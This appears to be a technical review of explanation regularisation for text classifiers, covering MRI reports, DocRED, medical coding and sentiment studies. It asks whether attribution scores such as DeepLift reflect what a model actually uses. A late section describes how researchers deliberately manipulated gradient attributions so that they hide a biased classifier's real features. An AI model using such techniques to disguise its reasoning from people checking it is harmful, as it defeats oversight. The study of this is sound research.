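For example, the classifier gives the full four-sentence report from the discussion of sufficiency a probability of 0.96 for "positive", so the program stops once a selection reaches 0.77. Suppose annotators marked both the displacement sentence and the mass-effect sentence.

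| Ranking, highest score first | Sentences returned | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement, mass effect, infarct, sinuses | Displacement | 100% | 50% |
| Infarct, displacement, mass effect, sinuses | Infarct, displacement | 50% | 50% |
| Infarct, sinuses, displacement, mass effect | Infarct, sinuses, displacement | 33% | 50% |

Precision is the share of returned sentences that annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked sentences that the program returned. When a report states a finding twice, even the best ranking gets only half the recall, because the program stops as soon as it has returned one sufficient sentence. Precision is therefore more informative for these reports. For the Wikipedia passages, where a relation often depends on two sentences together, it makes sense to use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

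For a classifier with two labels, the 0.8 condition on probability only matters when the original probability is above 0.625. If the original probability is 0.6, for example, the target is 0.48, and any selection that brings back the label already exceeds it.

### What the two terms did

Tang and colleagues trained classifiers with neither extra term, with attention supervision, with entropy maximisation, and with both. All the figures are percentages.

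| Training | Evidence precision, mass effect | Evidence precision, contrast enhancement | Evidence F1, DocRED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra term | 16.5 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 65.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Entropy | 15.8 | 25.2 | 69.9 |
| Both | 77.8 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

For mass effect, DeepLift's precision of 16.5% on the unregularised classifier is the same as the precision of returning the whole report as evidence. This means that residents marked about one sentence in six, so a random selection would have roughly the same precision. The sentences that DeepLift ranked highest for this classifier were therefore no more likely to be marked as evidence than any others.

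With both terms, more than three quarters of the returned sentences were marked. That is a very large gain from markings on about 33 reports, and most of it came from attention supervision. On DocRED the starting point was much higher and the gain much smaller, at 5.9 points. The two terms contributed about equally there, with separate gains of 3.1 and 2.7 points that nearly add up to the joint gain.

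Entropy maximisation behaved differently on the MRI reports. Alone, it lowered evidence precision slightly for mass effect and by 8.3 points for contrast enhancement, but when added to attention supervision it raised precision by 12.2 points for mass effect and 11.0 for contrast enhancement. More seriously, the label F1 for mass effect fell to 0.0, so the classifier didn't correctly identify any positive reports. The 15.8% in the table therefore can't refer to evidence for correctly identified cases of mass effect.

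A likely reason is that entropy maximisation does not help the classifier recognise what the marked sentences contribute. With only a few dozen marked reports, the easiest way for the classifier to become undecided about the shortened reports may be to lose confidence in "positive" on all reports. Attention supervision teaches it what the marked sentences contribute, and DocRED has enough labelled instances for it to learn this without that help. If this is right, anyone with a small dataset should avoid using the entropy term alone, and should check the classifier's labels before looking at any explanation.

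### Does the extraction procedure guarantee faithfulness?

Tang and colleagues argue that the extracted sentences are faithful because the classifier makes the same prediction when given only those sentences. This is a better argument than showing a picture of scores because it is based on the classifier's behaviour. It also doesn't require DeepLift to be accurate, since the program checks each selection before accepting it.

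The check does exclude some mistakes. In the invented hospital, DeepLift put 85% of the attribution on the midline shift, although the classifier relied on the template phrase. The extraction procedure would start with the midline shift, but the classifier would no longer predict "positive" from that alone, so the procedure would continue until the selection included the template phrase.

It would also include the midline shift, which had almost no effect on the prediction. The check tests the selection as a whole, so a selection can pass even if some of its sentences contribute little. In the four-sentence report, all three rankings produce a selection that passes, including the one that selects the sentences about the infarct and the clear sinuses.

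Every ranking passes this test, even a random one or one that deliberately puts the evidence last. If the program keeps adding sentences, it eventually has the whole report, and the classifier then makes the same prediction with the same probability. So the fact that the extracted sentences reproduce the prediction is no evidence that DeepLift ranked them well.

What does vary is how many sentences the program needs. For a report of ten sentences in random order, the average is easy to calculate, assuming that the other sentences have no effect:

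| What the classifier needs | Average number of sentences in random order | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular sentence | 5.5 | 1 |
| Either of two sentences | 3.7 | 1 |
| Any of three sentences | 2.8 | 1 |
| Two particular sentences together | 7.3 | 2 |

On the MRI reports, the average number of sentences needed fell from 2.84 without the extra terms to about 1.5 with them. An average of 2.84 is not obviously better than chance, because a random order would do as well on a ten-sentence report in which any one of three sentences was enough. An average of about 1.5 means the program often stops after the first sentence.

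The fall could have two causes, though. DeepLift may have become better at finding the sentences that matter to the classifier. Or the classifier may have become readier to commit itself on the basis of any single sentence, in which case a random ranking would have improved as well. The obvious control is to run the same procedure with random rankings on both classifiers. For short reports, an experimenter could go further and try every subset of sentences. This would give the smallest selection that reproduces the prediction, and DeepLift's number could then be placed between the best possible and the random one. (The label matters too. A classifier that outputs "negative" for almost any fragment will repeat a negative label after one sentence, whichever sentence comes first.)

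Before regularisation, the average selection had 2.84 sentences and a precision of 16.5%, which gives about 0.47 marked sentences. More than half of the selections would then contain none, yet the classifier repeated its prediction on them. With both regularisation terms, 1.5 sentences at 77.8% gives about 1.2 marked sentences. These figures are rough because they multiply averages, but they suggest that the classifier came to respond to different text. Unmarked text was often enough to reproduce the label before regularisation, whereas afterwards the selections that reproduced it nearly always included something a resident would accept as evidence. I find this more persuasive than the rise in precision alone, because it doesn't depend on believing the scores.

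With an average of 1.2, some selections could still contain no marked sentence, and only the counts for individual reports would show how many did.

On DocRED, the average number of sentences the classifier needed instead rose with regularisation, from 1.42 to 1.65. Evidence F1 rose too, so needing fewer sentences does not always mean better evidence, because a classifier can also need too few. *Three Sentences Are All You Need* (2021) found that one to three sentences are enough to decide most DocRED relations. *Did the Models Understand Documents?* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2023) later annotated 7,342 DocRED relations and found that at least 45% require more than one sentence. A person would then need at least 1.45 sentences on average. If the adapted dataset has a similar mix, the unregularised classifier, at 1.42, sometimes reached its answer from less text than a person could have.

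The entity names probably cause the difference. They are in the input however few sentences the program has added, and a model that Tang and colleagues gave only the two names reached 66.4% accuracy. When the names alone restore the prediction, the top-ranked sentence passes the check whatever it contains. Entropy maximisation counteracts this by training the classifier to give uncertain predictions when the input contains the names but not the evidence. The program then has to keep adding sentences until the input includes the evidence, so the rise to 1.65 may well be an improvement. Running the check with no sentences would show how many predictions the names can produce by themselves.

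### Keywords and labels

The markings for the MRI reports came from a keyword rule, so the classifier may have learned the rule rather than the medicine. DeepLift's scores for single words partly support this. With regularised training, the share of attribution rose from 7.3% to 18.9% on "effect" and from 28.6% to 37.9% on "enhancement".

The training encourages roughly this result. Attention supervision rewards attention to any token in a marked sentence, and the keyword is the only thing all the marked sentences share, so a classifier trained on about 33 such reports is likely to learn to look for it. The rise on these two words is therefore good evidence that the training signal affected DeepLift's scores, but weak evidence that the classifier understands the findings better.

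The test markings came from residents, so the gain in precision isn't strictly circular. But where the words "mass effect" appear in a report, a resident and the keyword rule will usually mark the same sentence. That is why the keyword baseline that Tang and colleagues include is the right comparison. A program that returns every sentence containing the keyword needs neither a classifier nor DeepLift, and it is easy to audit. The regularised classifier is worth using only if it does well on the sentences that such a program misses.

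The report with the displaced brain stem is one such success, since its opening sentence scores highly without using the words "mass effect". One example chosen for illustration can't show how often this happens. A fairer test would divide the 86 reports into those that name the finding and those that only describe it, and give the evidence precision for each group. Another test would replace "mass effect" with a paraphrase in the test reports. If the scores and the label stayed about the same, the classifier would have learned more than the keyword.

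In their abstract, Tang and colleagues report a gain in plausibility with no loss in accuracy, but label F1 on the MRI reports varied across the four kinds of training, most visibly in its collapse with entropy alone. Label errors also affect the explanations, because DeepLift explains whichever label the classifier predicts. If a classifier wrongly labels a positive report "negative", the program selects sentences that restore that prediction, and these will seldom be the ones a resident marked as evidence of mass effect.

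A classifier can therefore gain evidence precision by labelling more reports correctly, even if it treats the reports it already got right exactly as before. Suppose precision is 80% on positive reports that a classifier labels correctly and 10% on those it labels incorrectly. A classifier that labels about half of the positive reports correctly would have an overall precision of about 45%, and one that labels about 90% of them correctly would have about 73%. Comparing the classifiers only on reports that both label correctly would remove this effect.

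The test set has only 86 reports, so some of the differences could also be due to chance. If a classifier labels 90% of the reports correctly, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points, and it is wider for figures that depend only on the positive reports. A rise from 16.5 to 77.8 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could more easily explain the 12 points that the entropy term added to attention supervision.

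### Do DocRED models use the evidence people mark?

Other researchers have since tested DocRED models more directly, by changing the text and checking whether the predictions changed. They used the original task of finding all the relations in a passage, and different models from Tang and colleagues, so their results are more relevant to the dataset and the method than to Tang and colleagues' classifiers.

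Chen and colleagues first marked the evidence word by word in 699 passages. They considered the marking complete only when another annotator could no longer infer the relation with the marked words masked. If a model relies on the same words as people do, masking them should make most of its predictions disappear. They also replaced a marked word with its opposite, for instance changing "was" to "was not", and in a separate test they masked the entity names.

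| Model | F1 on the original passages | Predictions lost when evidence words are masked | Predictions changed by an opposite | F1 with names masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLOP, BERT | 61.1 | 20.2% | 9.6% | 6.4 |
| ATLOP, RoBERTa | 63.2 | 16.5% | 9.6% | 27.3 |
| DocuNet | 63.9 | 16.5% | 8.5% | 8.6 |
| SSAN | 62.1 | 13.7% | 8.8% | 35.4 |
| EIDER | 64.3 | 14.2% | 7.2% | 35.5 |
| KD | 67.1 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 29.7 |

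Without the words that people needed, the models kept 79 to 89% of their predictions. KD, the model with the highest F1, was the least affected by masking. Substituting opposites changed only slightly more predictions than substituting synonyms, which changed between 1.3% and 6.5%. The names mattered far more, and masking them cut F1 by at least a third and sometimes by nine tenths. A model that received only the names had an F1 of 53%, about 85% of its usual score.

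The usual objection to deletion tests is weaker here, because an unfamiliar input can easily explain why a prediction changes but less easily why it stays the same. Some predictions may also survive because the model has already learned the fact elsewhere. A model trained on text about Barack Obama doesn't need the passage to connect him with the United States. Relying on such prior knowledge may be harmless for someone collecting true facts, but it is an error for someone who wants to know what a document states. With a medical report, the patient is new, so the model has no prior knowledge to rely on.

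Sentence scores can hide this problem. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model correctly links the gymnast Věra Čáslavská to the Czech nationality. The words with the highest attributions include her name, "and", "1960" and a comma, whereas people relied on "their nation". Some of the model's words are in the same sentence as the human evidence, so a sentence-level comparison counts this as a match. Across the dataset, the mean average precision of the word rankings, measured against the words people marked, was below 10% for every model they could test.

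Those attributions came from Integrated Gradients, with vectors of zeros as the reference, and may be inaccurate. When Chen and colleagues gave the model only the two names with the top-ranked words between them, F1 was lower than with the names alone. Either the model hadn't used those words, or a string of loose words was too unlike a passage for it to classify well. The masking results don't depend on attributions and support the same suspicion.

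This limits what we can conclude from the DocRED figures of Tang and colleagues. Sentences that mention the two entities are more likely to be evidence than those that don't, so a ranking based only on where the names appear will agree with the marked sentences fairly often. That may be why evidence F1 was already 67.2 without regularisation. Xu and colleagues instead scored each sentence by how much the probability of a relation falls without it, and found similar agreement with the marked evidence, between 64 and 68 F1 for three ordinary models. A model could therefore have sentence-level agreement in the sixties and still ignore most of the words that people consider decisive.

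Xu and colleagues also found that unmarked sentences can affect predictions when they shouldn't. The model GAIN correctly predicted from a three-sentence passage that Brad Wilk was a member of Rage Against the Machine, but failed to do so after they removed the third sentence, about a record contract. They added a loss that penalises such changes in prediction, and agreement with the marked evidence rose by 2.5 to 3.7 points.

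It is less clear whether training on marked evidence cures the reliance on names. *DREEAM* (2023) gives two examples in which a model's attention was mainly on the full stops, and moved to the evidence sentences and to informative words such as "received" after training with marked evidence. Tang and colleagues report a similar shift, but DREEAM's training acted directly on attention. EIDER, in the table above, also uses marked evidence sentences, and it lost fewer predictions than either version of ATLOP when the evidence words were masked. Chen and colleagues nevertheless take EIDER as a sign that human evidence helps, because it performed well on a newly annotated set of passages. Using evidence sentences can apparently make a model more robust without making it depend much more on the words that make them evidence.

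Tang and colleagues' classifiers might do better, since entropy maximisation directly penalises confident predictions made without the marked sentences. But it removes whole sentences, so a classifier could avoid this penalty by relying on the names in those sentences. Masking only the decisive words, as Chen and colleagues did, would show whether the classifier relies on those words or on the names.

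Newer and larger models have the same weakness to some degree. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, replaced the names in DocRED passages with others of the same type, such as one song title with another, so the relations still held. The F1 of specialised models fell by 21 to 31%. Precision hardly changed, so the models mostly missed relations instead of inventing them. GPT-4 Turbo's F1, with three worked examples in the prompt, fell from 32.4 to 23.1. That model is now old and its score was low to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026. Specialised models still had the problem in 2025. He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, found that replacing the names in single sentences lowered one model's F1 from 70.8 to 44.4 on a standard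 dataset.

Meng and colleagues also used renaming in training, teaching models to give the same answers for the original and renamed passages. For their best model, this raised F1 on renamed passages from 57.0 to 68.9 and lowered it by 1.8 points on the originals. In a smaller model that they examined more closely, the words with high attributions also agreed better with the words marked by Chen and colleagues. The change in attribution scores accompanies a change in behaviour on altered text, which is the kind of support that the MRI experiments lack.

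DocRED's labels are another source of error. Its annotators missed many relations, which a later revision, Re-DocRED, adds. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) compares the two on 998 passages, where DocRED has 12,275 relations and Re-DocRED has 34,631. A pair of entities that DocRED leaves unlabelled may therefore be related. If a related pair enters a training set as an example of "no relation", the classifier learns to ignore sentences that do state a relation, and an attribution that highlights those sentences counts as a mistake.

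## Whether the classifier changes or only its explanation

The case for regularisation assumes that when training with marked evidence moves the attribution scores onto that evidence, the classifier comes to rely on it too. This assumption can fail because the training loss acts on one quantity inside the network, and the network can often change that quantity without changing what it computes.

Attention supervision shows how this can happen. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, t for the hospital's template phrase and m for the midline shift, each 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is absent. A lower layer computes a value at each phrase's position, and the top layer takes a weighted sum of the two values. Only the midline shift is marked as evidence.

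| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at the template's position | t | t |
| Value at the midline shift's position | m | (8t + m)/9 |
| Top-layer attention on the template | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Top-layer attention on the midline shift | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Output | 0.9t + 0.1m | 0.9t + 0.1m |
| Attention loss | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The two networks give the same output on every report, and they rely on the template to exactly the same extent. Network B's lower layer copies the template's signal into the position of the marked phrase, and its top layer reads the signal from there. Attention supervision still strongly favours network B, and a radiologist would approve of its attention weights.

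DeepLift propagates credit through both layers. With a reference of zeros and fixed attention weights, it assigns 0.9 to the template and 0.1 to the midline shift in both networks. Researchers can therefore test the premise by supervising one attribution method and inspecting the trained classifier with others. If only the supervised attribution changes, training has probably lowered the loss without changing what the classifier uses.

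### Guided and unguided attributions

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz ran this test on sentiment classifiers in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They used a RoBERTa variant for long texts and trained it on 6,920 sentences from film reviews. The marked words came from a rule that converts people's ratings of short phrases into evidence for the whole sentence. They ran each kind of training 15 times with different random seeds.

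They guided one of three attributions at a time: top-layer attention, attention rollout or input-times-gradient. They also inspected every classifier with ALTI and DecompX, which track each token's contribution to the vectors in successive layers. They did not test DeepLift, and the most similar method in the comparison was input-times-gradient.

The main measure of plausibility is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would get 50%. The table gives this measure for each method, followed by the classifiers' label F1.

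| | No guidance | Attention guided | Attention guided, low loss forced | Rollout guided, low loss forced | Input-times-gradient guided, low loss forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
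| DecompX, with output layer | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| Label F1, film-review sentences | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Label F1, full film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

Ordinary attention guidance raised the agreement between attention and the marked words from 35.6 to 78.6. ALTI's agreement with those words rose by 5.5 points, and that of the other methods barely changed. The attention weights of the lower layers barely changed either, which fits the copying in network B. Guidance also had little effect on how the unguided methods ranked words within a text. Their rankings for a guided classifier and an ordinary one agreed about as well as their rankings for two ordinary classifiers with different seeds.

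The unguided methods can detect a real change, because their results changed a lot when rollout was guided and the loss was forced down. Input-times-gradient is weak evidence, since it does no better than chance on the ordinary classifier. But ALTI and DecompX did best when Ferreira and colleagues used deletion tests to compare the methods on that classifier.

"Low loss forced" refers to a different way of training. Normally the explanation loss is one term in a sum, and the researchers chose its weight by how well the classifier predicted labels. Under those conditions, guiding rollout achieved almost nothing (27.9 to 28.7). The explanation loss ended at 0.064, although training on that loss alone could bring it down to 0.032. The alternative is to minimise the label loss subject to a limit:

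minimise label loss, with explanation loss ≤ b

where b is close to the lowest explanation loss that training can reach. For attention, even this limit left rollout, input-times-gradient and DecompX where they were. For rollout, it moved every method.

The two-phrase network shows why rollout is harder to satisfy by copying. Rollout multiplies the attention weights along each path from the input to the top and adds up the paths. In network B, the template reaches the output directly with weight 0.1 and through the midline shift's position with weight 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Its rollout score is therefore still 0.9, so copying has not lowered it. If a word's rollout score were exactly zero, no chain of attention could carry its content to the output. A very small score is a weaker guarantee, because a small weight can multiply a large vector.

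Guiding input-times-gradient had a less general effect. Its own score rose by 31 points, but the score for DecompX with the output layer rose by only 3. This matters for putting DeepLift in the loss, because common software makes DeepLift behave much like input-times-gradient on a Transformer.

Forcing the scores onto the marked words also reduced accuracy, so the classifiers that relied more on those words were worse at predicting labels. Guiding rollout lowered label F1 by about three points on sentences like those in training. Guiding input-times-gradient lowered F1 on full film reviews by 15 points on average, though the results varied widely from run to run. Perhaps the marked words leave out something the label depends on, or the limit made the network harder to train.

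Ordinary attention guidance, by contrast, slightly improved F1 on texts from other sources, mainly because fewer runs did badly. But the classifiers showed no sign of relying more on the marked words. Better accuracy on new texts is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has started to use the words people mark.

### DeepLift on hospital discharge summaries

Edin and colleagues measured DeepLift itself in their study of medical coding. Their classifier assigns codes to discharge summaries of up to 6,000 tokens. They trained it on about 47,900 summaries, of which 181 had marked evidence. For their supervised version, they added a loss that pulls attention weights towards the marked passages. They compared this version with training on labels alone and with the three methods that need no marked evidence: a gradient penalty, token masking and adversarial training. They ran each method ten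 times.

The test set has 61 summaries, with about 14 codes each. The researchers chose a score threshold on separate data and counted every token above it as evidence. The table gives the F1 of those tokens against the marked ones. Random scores give 0.4.

| Training | Attention | Input-times-gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 36.6 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 31.2 |
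| Attention supervised with marked evidence | 42.2 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 37.7 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 32.2 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| Adversarial training | 35.4 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 30.9 |

Supervision raised attention's F1 by 5.6 points and DeepLift's by 0.1. Judging by the spread between runs, the 95% margin on DeepLift's change is about ±1.3 points, so a gain like attention's is very unlikely. (The margin covers differences between training runs, not the small number of test summaries.)

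Other measures are slightly more mixed. After supervision, DeepLift found at least one token in 48.9% of the marked passages, up from 45.1%. Its precision fell from 31.2% to 29.2%, however, as one would expect if the chosen threshold let more tokens through. Measures that need no threshold changed less. The share of marked tokens among DeepLift's top five rose from 25.8% to 26.2%, and the area under the precision–recall curve stayed at 24.1. The classifier's prediction errors don't explain the lack of a gain, because DeepLift's F1 on correctly predicted codes was 33.2 before supervision and 33.0 after.

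Edin and colleagues suspect that supervision mainly makes attention a better explanation and leaves the classifier's logic unchanged. If the classifier had started to use better evidence, the change should have appeared in the results of several attribution methods.

Their analysis of uninformative tokens supports this. Punctuation and formatting marks make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of the tokens in marked passages. Attention often gave such tokens high weights, though how often varied greatly between runs. This is probably because lower layers store information from nearby words at these positions, and the label loss doesn't determine which positions they use. When the researchers set the attention scores of these tokens to zero, without retraining, F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2, about two thirds of the gain from supervision.

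They also multiplied each token's attention weight by its input-times-gradient score and called the result AttInGrad. On the classifier trained with labels only, AttInGrad reached an F1 of 41.5, close to the 42.2 of supervised attention. Changing only the explanation method therefore worked nearly as well as training the classifier with marked evidence.

The architecture makes copying the most plausible explanation. The classifier predicts each code from a single weighted sum of the token vectors, and it has no CLS token that could pick up information early and carry it past the supervised attention layer. If the attention weights change while the labels and the unguided scores stay much the same, the lower layers have probably moved the information to different token vectors.

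Something about the classifier did change, though. DeepLift's comprehensiveness stayed at 0.76, but its sufficiency worsened from 0.18 to 0.26 (lower is better). Sufficiency worsened by similar amounts for input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients, and by slightly more for attention. Because the shift affects all the methods, it suggests that the supervised classifier needs more text to predict a code. It isn't evidence that DeepLift became less accurate, because such scores are not comparable between classifiers without normalisation, as the same group argues elsewhere.

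The gradient penalty and token masking each raised DeepLift's F1 by a point, more than supervision did. These gains are small, and with margins of about ±1.1 and ±1.4 points, they may or may not be real. Results on a larger set of 242 summaries were similar. Edin and colleagues hoped to show that these methods work by making the classifier rely on fewer words, but the entropy of the attribution scores barely changed. They call that analysis inconclusive because other changes in the scores could have hidden the effect.

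### Four attribution methods on DocRED

The DocRED experiment suggests the opposite. Tang and colleagues used four attribution methods to rank the sentences for two classifiers, one trained with labels only and one trained with both attention supervision and entropy maximisation. Their loss acted on attention weights and outputs, so it did not directly train the scores from any of the four methods. The figures are evidence F1.

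| Method | No extra term | Both terms | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 54.0 | 70.8 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.6 | 70.3 | 9.7 |
| DeepLift | 67.3 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Input Gradient | 68.3 | 73.5 | 5.2 |

All four rose, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 14.3 points to 3.2. By the reasoning that counted against attention supervision in the other two studies, the classifier itself seems to have changed.

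However, the four results are less independent than they look, because every method used the same stopping rule, which adds sentences until the classifier restores its prediction. Suppose a passage has two marked sentences, and a method ranks them first and second both before and after regularisation. If the ordinary classifier restores its prediction from the first sentence alone, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%. If the regularised classifier restores it only with both, F1 rises by 33 points to 100%, although the ranking is the same. Regularisation increased the average number of sentences returned with DeepLift, bringing it closer to the 1.59 that annotators marked. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stopping point, which would still reflect a change in the classifier but would not show whether DeepLift's ranking improved.

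Another result from the same experiment was obtained without attributions. Tang and colleagues gave the classifier each sentence of a passage separately and kept the two with the most confident predictions. They then compared those two with the marked evidence and checked how accurately the classifier labelled the relation from the pair.

| Training | Evidence F1 of the two sentences | Label accuracy, whole passage | Label accuracy, two sentences |
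| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra term | 39.2 | 83.0 | 73.9 |
| Attention | 43.9 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| Entropy | 52.3 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| Both | 66.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 |

Regularisation changed how this classifier responds to text. The ordinary classifier's confidence was a poor guide to the evidence. Taking the first two sentences of each passage gives an F1 of 47.9. With both regularisation terms, the classifier was most confident on sentences people had marked, and it lost only about one point of accuracy when it read only those sentences.

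The table also shows a larger difference between the two terms than DeepLift does. With DeepLift's rankings, attention supervision and entropy maximisation each appeared to help by about three points. In the test with single sentences, attention supervision raised evidence F1 by 4.7 points and barely changed accuracy from two sentences, while entropy maximisation raised evidence F1 by 13.1 points and accuracy by 4.6. If attention supervision mostly rearranges the inside of the network, it should have little effect on such a test. Entropy maximisation has to change the output because it acts on the output when evidence is missing.

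Entropy maximisation trains the classifier on shortened passages, so a test with single sentences resembles that training and favours this method. This training may help explain LIME's large gain, because LIME computes its scores from texts with random deletions. A classifier could also respond correctly to a single marked sentence but still rely on something else when given the whole passage.

### Why the studies disagree

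The entropy term explains part of the difference, since neither of the other two studies used anything like it. But it can't explain the result on brain MRI reports, where attention supervision alone greatly raised the precision of DeepLift's evidence. The opposite happened with the discharge summaries, although both studies supervised attention and measured DeepLift.

The amount of data may be the main reason attention supervision changed the labels in the MRI study but hardly affected them in the coding and sentiment studies. The MRI classifier learned from only a few hundred reports, and their labels were noisy because radiologists had assigned them from the images rather than the text. With so little data, many ways of fitting the labels are almost equally good, so attention supervision can decide between them. The label scores support this: with attention supervision alone, F1 for contrast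 enhancement rose from 60.9 to 81.0, which could not have happened if only the explanation had changed. In the other two studies, thousands of labelled texts had already determined which features were useful. A network trained on that much data can most easily lower the attention loss by moving information around internally while still using the same features.

The share of texts with markings also differs. It was 10% for the MRI reports and DocRED but only 0.4% for the discharge summaries, which makes the small effect there less surprising. Too few markings can't be the only explanation for small effects, because the sentiment study had marked words for all of its training sentences and still found little change outside attention.

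Scoring sentences instead of tokens could also change the measured agreement. Suppose the evidence for a code is the single word "hypertension", and supervision moves DeepLift's scores from another paragraph to the words around "hypertension". Sentence-level agreement improves because the right sentence now has the highest score, but the word itself may rank no higher than before, leaving token-level agreement the same. Pooling the coding study's DeepLift scores by sentence would show whether this happened, without new training.

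The markings in the coding study are incomplete too. If a summary mentions hypertension several times, annotators may have marked only the first mention. A classifier that learned to use all the mentions would gain little in F1, or even lose some. This could hide an improvement in DeepLift. It should also have held back attention, which improved anyway, but attention's training followed the annotators' habits, including any preference for first mentions, and this gave it an advantage.

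An experiment could separate these explanations by training classifiers on random subsets of one dataset, from a few hundred texts to all of them, with each term alone and both together. For each classifier, the researchers would report a fixed number of top-ranked sentences and how the label changes when those sentences are deleted from the whole document. Fixing the number removes the effect of the stopping rule. If attention supervision changed which sentences DeepLift ranked highest only on the small subsets, and the deletions confirmed the change, the amount of data would be the likely cause.

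### Changing the attributions on purpose

The studies so far test whether training unintentionally obscures what a classifier uses. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) obscured it deliberately. They started with an ordinary BERT classifier and trained a second, smaller network to have large gradients on chosen words, such as the first word of the text, and the same output for every label. They then added the two outputs together, so that the BERT classifier determines the label while the second network dominates the gradients.

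This works because a gradient measures slope, and a function can be steep without going anywhere. Take a unit that computes

g(x) = 0.001 × sin(1000x)

A part of the network whose value stays between −0.001 and 0.001 can hardly affect a prediction. But its slope can be as large as 1, which could exceed the slope of the part that mostly determines the prediction.

For sentiment, the combined classifier gave the same label as the original on 99% of texts, but the share of texts in which a gradient score ranked the first word highest rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. Wang and colleagues also tested a deliberately biased classifier that distinguishes surgeons from physicians in short biographies. The change lowered the gradient scores of gender pronouns from 15% above those of an average word to 56% below, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

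The manipulation had little effect on Integrated Gradients, which ranked the first word highest in 2.8% of the sentiment texts, compared with 2.2% before, and still gave the gender pronouns scores well above average. Averaging the slope over a long path cancels most of the ripples. When the researchers also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, the figure for the first word rose to 47.8% on sentiment, but only to 5.6% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A gradient penalty can therefore make a classifier easier to disguise, even if it was meant to make the classifier more robust.

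The tests did not include DeepLift, and its resistance to this kind of manipulation would depend on the software. For the unit above, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1, the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of about 0.0008. Software that falls back on the plain gradient gives 0.56, about 700 times as much. DeepLift might resist the manipulation where the software applies the Rescale rule and fail where it uses the gradient instead.

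A second network like this is added deliberately, so the result shows what is possible, not what usually happens. Changing a single network's gradients through its training loss is closer to regularisation. According to Wang and colleagues, *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo et al., 2019) did this for image classifiers. When Wang's group tried the approach on text classifiers, accuracy fell noticeably. Hiding what drives the predictions may therefore reduce accuracy when the same weights must produce both the labels and the misleading gradients.

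These results are most worrying when the loss includes the attribution that people later use as evidence. The experiments that measured DeepLift did not include that attribution in the loss.

### Newer classifiers and other targets

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) extends the question to other architectures, though still to small models. It supervised the final-layer attention of BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and two decoders, Pythia (160 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million). Most large language models are decoders. In a decoder, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which should limit copying to one direction, although a marked phrase near the end of a report could still hold information from almost all the text before it.

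The researchers scored the models' predicted labels but not their attributions. Across 14 versions of six datasets, average F1 improved with attention supervision in six cases for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. After the researchers allowed for differences between the three runs, five of these gains held up for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. The best result was a 14% rise in BERT's F1 for recognising arguments on topics absent from training. The other three models showed no such benefit, so the effect of attention supervision on one architecture may not carry over to another.

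Kamp and colleagues also asked whether markings help more when the marked words are sufficient by themselves. They calculated the usual sufficiency score, where lower is better, for the marked words and the correct label. They expected low scores to go with correct predictions but found something closer to the reverse, most clearly for BERT and GPT-Neo. They interpret sufficiency as measuring the influence of the surrounding text rather than how informative the marked words are.

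Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated, though. If the score is 0.8, the probability of the correct label given the whole text must be at least 0.8, so the prediction is correct. If the score is −0.8, that probability is at most 0.2, so the prediction is nearly always wrong. Very high scores would therefore go with correct predictions, and very low scores with wrong ones, even if the surrounding text had no special role. The finding is still a reason not to choose training evidence by its sufficiency score alone.

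*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) replaces human markings with scores from other models. The target for each word combines LIME scores from Llama 3 8B, Integrated Gradients scores from an earlier copy of the classifier, and a new score that also comes from Llama. For the new score, Llama receives the full list of possible labels and many versions of the text with random words missing. A linear model then estimates how much each word raises the probability of the correct label. The list of labels is meant to highlight words that distinguish similar labels, such as "check" in a request to check an alarm rather than set one.

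The researchers trained RoBERTa to bring its own Integrated Gradients scores close to these targets. On a set of banking questions with 77 labels, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%. They also built a harder test by adding keywords from a confusable label or substituting them for the original keywords. Accuracy on that test rose from 70.3% to 85.0%, which shows without relying on any attribution that the classifier's responses to altered text had changed.

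It is less clear that the targets' content caused all the improvement. Using only the scores from the earlier copy of the classifier, which contain no outside knowledge, raised accuracy on the harder test to 77.9%. The researchers also used their new score to decide which labels to confuse in that test, which may have favoured classifiers trained with that score.

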